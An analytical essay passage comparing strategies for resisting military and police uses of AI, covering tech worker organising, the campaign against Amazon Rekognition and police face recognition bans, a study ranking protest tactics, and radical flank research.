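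Automation affects refusals as well as resignations. If nine engineers refused to build a security feature today, as nine did at Google in 2018, a manager could ask one willing colleague to build much of it with AI agents. The nine could still object publicly, but their refusal would probably delay the company less.

The effect on a strike is less obvious. Suppose 100 engineers maintain a product, and AI then allows 20 to do the same work. Organisers now have to persuade only 20 people to strike, instead of 100. But the company also needs only 20 replacements, and it could hire them from the 80 engineers it laid off, who already know the product. The remaining 20 have more bargaining power than the original 100 only if they can do something the other 80 can't.

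Some researchers do seem to be in that position. IPS Journal argues that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train and difficult to replace, which fits what Fried and Mills reported about elite researchers. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which also suggests that those employees were hard to replace.

Both views can be right, because ordinary engineers have probably lost leverage since 2018 while a few researchers have gained it. This is bad for organisers, since the people with the most power need a union least and often hold the most valuable shares. Their colleagues also can't vote them out if they use their influence badly. The 2023 letter was so effective partly because these researchers and the rest of the staff wanted the same thing.

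The change weakens workers, but it has also made them more willing to organise. Freedman said that conversations about organising at Google had doubled in a year, and other organisers report similar interest. Few workers have unionised, though. IPS Journal puts union membership in American professional and technical services at 1.3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across the private sector.

### Speaking for people who are policed or bombed

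Even if engineers regained all their leverage, abolitionists would still object that the people with the most at stake in an AI system, those whom police track or armies bomb with it, don't work for the company that makes it. Stahly-Butts and Akbar ask of any reform whether it shifts power to the people most affected. A union veto at Google would shift power from executives to engineers rather than to those people. Engineers might then settle for limits that others would find unacceptable.

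The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter of February 2026 shows this is a real danger. The limits its signatories asked for would have left the Pentagon free to conduct mass surveillance of non-Americans, and to kill people abroad as long as a human was involved. The signatories were defending limits that Anthropic had already drawn, and may have thought they had no chance of winning broader ones. But a family in Gaza or Yemen would hardly have chosen that compromise.

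Organisers can reply that refusing to build something doesn't require anyone's permission. An engineer who declines to work on a targeting system speaks only for herself, and the people it would target are unlikely to object to her refusal. She also has access to information that they lack. Palestinians could not read Google's or Microsoft's internal documents, and the public learned how Israel used the companies' services partly through leaks from inside them. Some campaigns also include people from outside the workforce, such as No Tech for Apartheid, which brings Google and Amazon staff together with Jewish and Muslim campaign groups.

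This answer works well for refusal but much less well for bargaining. When a union negotiates over which uses to allow, its members are deciding which risks other people will bear. They could reduce the problem by consulting those people before agreeing to terms, or by asking for an outside body on which those people have seats. Mazo's proposal for elected worker representatives on company boards would not reduce it, because only employees would vote.

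Some workers are also among the people affected, which weakens the objection. Fasica Gebrekidan fled the war in Tigray and then found work in Nairobi moderating footage of it. Few engineers in California or London have had that experience, which is one reason a movement that includes data workers would have a better claim to represent the public.

In Kenya, the moderators and the Ethiopian petitioners have cooperated without either group claiming to speak for the other. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who led the moderators' case, also led the suit over the violence in Ethiopia. Each group decides for itself what it would accept from Meta. The moderators are asking for compensation and care, and the petitioners for safer algorithms, more moderators and a fund for victims.

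## How the strategies have been compared and combined

Moderators and petitioners in Kenya have both put pressure on Meta. The fullest combination of reform, worker organising and abolition so far has been an American campaign against police use of face recognition, which drew in many more kinds of participants, including academics, civil rights groups, Amazon employees, shareholders and city councils.

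### The campaign against police face recognition

Researchers acted first. In October 2016 Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, which warned that American police could search the faces of more than 100 million people with almost no legal limits. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well three commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. The programs misclassified less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one of them misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, but the results gave people good reason to doubt the identifications too.

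Civil rights groups then turned to Amazon, which was selling police an image-analysis service, Rekognition. Its face comparison feature estimates how likely two pictures are to show the same person, so officers can check a still from a security camera against an archive of mugshots. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of 48 other groups asked Amazon to stop selling the service to governments. In June, 500 Amazon employees cited the ACLU's findings in an open letter demanding that the company stop selling face recognition to the police, according to Boag and colleagues. They also wanted Amazon to drop Palantir as a customer because of its work for the immigration authorities. Amazon's staff were joining a campaign that outsiders had started, whereas at Google that spring staff had protested against Maven before academics joined them.

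The police in Orlando, one of two forces in an Amazon pilot programme, ended their test the same month (Detrick, 2018, *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*), but later resumed it and gave up in 2019 after technical problems. The ACLU then ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots, according to Fortune (2020). Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted weaker matches than the company recommended for police work. Amazon kept selling Rekognition, although by that summer the coalition had grown to 70 organisations and had the support of hundreds of thousands of petitioners and some of Amazon's own shareholders, according to Privacy SOS.

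In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition. About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

George Floyd's murder on 25 May 2020 brought tens of millions of people out to protest. On 8 June IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face comparison, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. The next day Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" (Common Dreams, 2021).

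### What each part contributed

Amazon resisted researchers, campaigners and its own staff for two years and then gave way 16 days after Floyd's murder. The protests determined the timing, but they don't explain why the companies gave up face recognition in particular, since most protesters were demanding changes to the police themselves.

Boag and colleagues argue that companies looked for a ready-made response, and that years of research and campaigning had supplied one. The 2014 protests over a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri, support this argument, because the reform already available then was the body camera. The comparison is imperfect, because Amazon did not launch Rekognition until late 2016.

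The city bans applied regardless of who supplied the software, which no company's withdrawal could achieve. They also showed the companies that elected officials would vote against the technology.

The contribution of Amazon's employees is the hardest to establish. The 500 signatories were less than 0.1 per cent of the workforce, and there is no public record of engineers refusing to work on Rekognition. The Associated Press's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* lists the company's workers among those who pressed for a halt, but says Amazon did not explain why it extended the pause. The employees' letter probably made it harder to dismiss the outside campaign as ignorant of the technology, but nothing suggests the letter would have succeeded alone.

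The withdrawals also cost the companies little. Amazon had only a few known police customers for face comparison, and Microsoft said it had none in the United States. Police mostly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling. Amazon's moratorium therefore fits the prediction that firms keep reforms that cost them little.

Evidence about accuracy helped the campaign but could also have undermined it. IBM and Microsoft improved their programs after *Gender Shades*, so an objection based only on errors would have weakened each year. The ACLU also objected on grounds of privacy and free speech, which greater accuracy would not resolve. A system that recognised everyone perfectly would be fairer to Black suspects, but it would also let the police record everyone who attended a demonstration.

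### Rekognition and the bans in 2026

Amazon's moratorium formally remains in force. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, apply it to "police departments" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing persons. But the same terms include rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses the feature in criminal investigations. Such an agency must have a trained person examine the evidence before acting on a match that could affect someone's liberties, and must tell the public how it uses face recognition. Except in emergencies, it also needs an independent review, such as a warrant, before it can watch one person for a sustained period. These rules would be unnecessary if the moratorium covered every such agency, so Amazon presumably does not count some of them as police departments.

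In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was planning to use Amazon's Rekognition, and S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York privacy group, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium on police use. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, and that Rekognition has many features unrelated to comparing faces. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee, Charles Forrest, has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to police in the UK, which the company denies.

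The wording doesn't cover armies. On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). The documents don't establish how certain a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether Rekognition led to any particular arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. AWS said it could not see what its customers were doing. A staff group, Amazon Worker Intifada, responded with one petition for employees and another for the public (Saunders 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*). Its members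 want Amazon to stop selling face recognition to Israel, which is much the same demand that employees made about a different customer in the first staff letter eight years earlier.

Bans on police use of facial recognition have lost ground. Five more municipalities adopted them in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), Virginia decided to lift its ban on local police use a year after approving it, amid rising crime and heavier lobbying by the technology's developers. Vermont, whose ban had been almost total, made an exception for investigating sex crimes against children.

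New Orleans went furthest in the other direction. Its council banned police face recognition in 2020 but voted 4 to 2 in July 2022 to allow it for violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). The police then went beyond the new rules. According to the ACLU, they secretly received live alerts for two years from Project NOLA, a private camera network that scanned passing faces for wanted people, and the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to loosen the law, but the council put off its decision that September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025).

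Even a ban that survives may have gaps. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that some police forces read their local bans as allowing them to use results another agency had obtained. An ACLU lawyer replied that the ban in Northampton, Massachusetts, had no such exception and forbade the city to spend even staff time on face recognition. He seems right about that law, but people can't challenge the practice until they discover it.

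A federal law would close many of these gaps. On 25 September 2026, five Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would also make some federal grants to states conditional on matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Earlier versions never passed. The ACLU sued twice in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, on behalf of people arrested after false matches.

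### Counting protests at Google and Microsoft

One campaign can't show which tactics usually work, so Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project*, counted the actions employees had taken at two companies and asked activists to rank possible actions.

To count workers' actions, Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched an archive of American newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025. The search returned 11,859 articles. He and a colleague picked out 1,201 by title, read them in full and kept 154, which described 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Unlike Boag and colleagues, he included actions people took alone, such as resigning or leaking a document.

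Of the 153 actions, 33 were anonymous leaks, 33 were quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 were lawsuits against the employer. The most common causes were working conditions (43 actions), diversity and discrimination (24), and Palestine and war (22). The campaigns against military contracts alone therefore give a misleading idea of what workers at these companies usually complain about.

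Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have since declined. Abdalla suggests that employers' crackdowns may have discouraged people, but acknowledges that newspapers may have covered fewer protests. Coverage matters, because only about 40 per cent of the actions also appear in Collective Action in Tech, the archive that Boag and colleagues used. But both sources show the decline, which makes it more believable.

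### What five activists think works

Abdalla also listed 37 types of action, with help from eight current and former employees of large technology companies. He then asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft staff who had taken part in protests to compare these actions. Each question showed four actions, and respondents chose the ones with the most and the least impact. They answered similar questions about risk.

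An action's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as most impactful minus the share in which they chose it as least impactful. Scores run from −1 to 1. If an activist sees "striking" in eight questions and picks it as most impactful in five and least impactful in one, her answers give it a score of five-eighths minus one-eighth, or 0.5.

The activists generally thought that riskier actions had more impact. Among protests, they rated strikes and disruptive workplace actions highest on both risk and impact. They considered unionising risky, but thought community building, which includes unionising, was among the most effective approaches in the long run, though much less useful in an emergency. They gave leaks good ratings, especially public ones, and gave legal action and deliberately slow work poor ones. They thought resigning was risky and not very effective, although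 they rated leaving in protest above leaving quietly. Building a competing product stood out because they rated its impact high and its risk fairly low.

Violence and sabotage, which Abdalla grouped together, received the highest scores for both risk and impact.

All of these scores are opinions. Only five people answered all 74 questions, and the rest answered a small part of the set. Abdalla didn't define "impact" for them, so one might have been thinking of publicity and another of cancelled contracts. The rankings were consistent when he repeatedly split the answers in half and compared the two halves, with a correlation of 0.92, but a handful of activists from the same movement can easily share a mistake. They also scored some actions that hardly any tech workers have tried, so they had few if any results to base those scores on.

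The available outside evidence only partly supports the activists' views. Leaks did help make Microsoft cut off an Israeli surveillance unit, and resignations at Google DeepMind in 2026 changed little. But lawsuits, which the activists rated poorly, have won Kenyan moderators the right to take Meta to trial.

### Radical flanks

Abdalla uses his results to argue that tech workers need a radical flank, a part of the movement with more far-reaching aims or tactics. Suppose one group of engineers asks for an ethics board and another demands an end to all military work. Executives who would have refused the board may now see it as the easier concession. But they may also treat both groups as extremists, or moderate colleagues may stop signing anything. Abdalla accepts that a radical flank can discredit the whole movement, and advises moderates to be ready to benefit from the attention it attracts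 and not to rush to condemn it.

The evidence for this comes from outside the workplace and is mixed. Herbert Haines (1984) studied the finances of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups received much more money from outside donors as other parts of the movement became more radical. Haines concluded that donors, many of them white, had become keener to support the moderates. The study is good evidence about fundraising, but it doesn't show whether the extra money led to changes in the law, and civil rights were also attracting more attention for other reasons.

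Elizabeth Tompkins (2015) statistically compared nonviolent campaigns with and without violent flanks across many countries. Governments were more likely to repress the campaigns with violent flanks, and repressed them more severely. She did not find that violent flanks necessarily stopped campaigns from making progress. Repression may also provoke violence, which makes it difficult to tell which came first.

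Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about factions of the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate faction more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by contrast. The effect came from radical tactics, not a radical agenda.

That result is awkward for abolitionists who hope a sweeping demand will make other people's demands look reasonable. It is not an argument for violence, because participants only reported their attitudes after reading a description. The experiments could not measure what happens when real people get hurt, the police make arrests or an employer dismisses everyone involved.

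Radical aims and violent means are separate. Someone can seek the end of all military AI through petitions and votes, or use violence over a modest grievance. The people who demanded a complete ban on police face recognition pursued that radical aim peacefully. Their demand may have made Amazon's one-year pause look like a compromise, though there is no evidence that executives saw it that way.

Abdalla agrees that radical flanks need not be violent, but argues that activists should not rule out violence in all circumstances. His rankings give that argument very little support, because they record a few people's guesses. Boag and colleagues rely on research by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent movements against oppressive governments were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Abdalla cites critics who accuse such researchers of choosing their cases selectively.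 Even if the critics are right, nobody has shown that violence would help workers change a company's contracts, and it would harm people who had no say in the decision.

Peaceful disruption also carries a different risk in a workplace than in a country, because a company can dismiss its workers but a government can't dismiss its citizens. Google fired about 50 people after the sit-ins of 2024. Abdalla points out that companies aren't democracies, so the charge that a disruptive minority is undemocratic has less force there. That is a fair reply about legitimacy, but it doesn't help the people who lose their jobs.

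### Unions, shareholders and new institutions

Unions can ally with people outside the workforce through "bargaining for the common good", in which a union asks local residents what they need before contract talks and adds some of it to its demands. According to Boag and colleagues, Los Angeles teachers held listening sessions before their 2019 strike, then demanded green space for children and a legal defence fund for immigrant parents as well as better conditions for themselves. These demands gave parents more reason to support a strike that closed their children's schools.

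A union at an AI company could hold similar sessions with people whom police or armies track using its products, but the employer could still legally refuse to discuss what those people asked for. Los Angeles teachers also had parents who voted in school board elections, whereas a family in Gaza has no comparable influence over Google.

Employees who own shares can put pressure on the board as investors. In 2019 Amazon staff publicly backed a shareholder resolution asking the company to report on its plans for climate change and for using less fossil fuel. The resolution failed, with 30 per cent in favour. The employees kept organising and called a walkout for September. The day before the walkout, Amazon announced its Climate Pledge, a promise to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement ten years early. The resolution gave staff a respectable way to raise the issue in public, and the threatened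 walkout probably made the issue more urgent.

Shareholders also voted on Rekognition that year, and were much more willing to ask for information than to give up sales. A proposal to stop selling it to governments won about 2 per cent of the vote, while one that asked only for an independent study won about 28 per cent. In its 2022 statement to shareholders, Amazon listed the police moratorium among its actions against misuse, so the company could now use a concession to protesters to reassure investors. Resolutions are even less likely to pass at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control the vote through special shares.

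Workers can also leave and start their own organisations, an option Abdalla thinks tech workers neglect. If every large company does the same objectionable work, an engineer who moves from one to another changes nothing, but a competitor that refuses the work can take customers and staff from those that accept it. Timnit Gebru founded a research institute, DAIR, a year after Google forced her out. The institute lets researchers criticise AI without a company's approval, although it doesn't compete with Google's products.

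Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, is the most successful example of leaving to start a new laboratory. It also shows why this strategy is difficult. Training a leading model costs so much that a new laboratory needs large investors and fast growth, and Anthropic later sold to the military and dropped its pledge to pause. People still fiercely dispute whether its founders improved the industry or added another competitor to the race.

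Workers' knowledge can have more lasting effects if it shapes the law. Kate Andrias, a professor of labour law at Columbia, argued in *The New Labor Law* (2016) that unions should bargain for whole industries, with the government taking part. One of her examples was the New York wage board that raised pay for fast-food workers in 2015 after hearing from workers, employers and the public. A similar board for AI could require companies to disclose how armies and police use their models, and workers could tell it which safeguards fail in practice. A rule that covered every supplier would also address rivals taking over contracts that one company refuses. But governments are often the customers that employees object to, and a government that wants unrestricted military AI is unlikely to create a board to restrict it.

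### When the strategies conflict

An ethics adviser needs the trust of executives whom a campaigner may need to embarrass. When outsiders escalate a campaign, managers may stop sharing plans with anyone they suspect of sympathising with it. Abdalla recognises that people who leave lose information and contacts, but says access is worth less once a company has changed its rules and contracts to make dissent ineffective.

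Some activists think it is morally wrong to stay. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla quotes, wrote that "organizing does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely". He thinks workers should resign or get themselves fired as loudly as possible. The most committed workers are the most likely to take this advice, and a union organiser would lose them if they did.

Concessions can also divide a coalition. People who worried mainly about misidentification could accept Amazon's moratorium as a victory, but it fell far short for those who wanted no police face recognition at all. National campaigners kept going, welcoming the moratorium's extension in 2021 while calling for a federal ban, but cities stopped passing new bans soon afterwards. The companies' withdrawals may have made the issue seem less urgent, but the rise in crime could also explain the change, and the dates alone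 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The campaigners might have avoided some of this by agreeing in advance what would count as enough. For example, they could have treated a temporary pause as a reason to press for legislation before it expired, and said so publicly on the day Amazon announced the pause. This is easier to agree on when the groups know what each strategy can realistically achieve.

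| Strategy | Target | Source of power | Typical gain | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reform | Managers and product rules | Expertise and access | A safeguard, a review or a contract limit | Managers overrule it or later withdraw it |
| Worker organising | The employer | Labour that is hard to replace, and publicity | Better conditions, or an end to one contract | Too few people act, or a rival takes the work |
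| Abolitionist campaign | The customer or the institution | Public pressure, votes and law | A cancelled programme or a ban | Officials repeal the ban or find a way round it |
| Shareholder resolution | The board | Votes and investors' concern about reputation | Disclosure or a public pledge | Investors or founders vote it down |
| Competing institution | The market or the research field | Skilled staff, money and customers | A working alternative | It stays small or adopts its rivals' habits |
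| Industry-wide regulation | Every supplier | The state, informed by workers | A rule that rivals must also follow | Legislators delay, or exempt the government |
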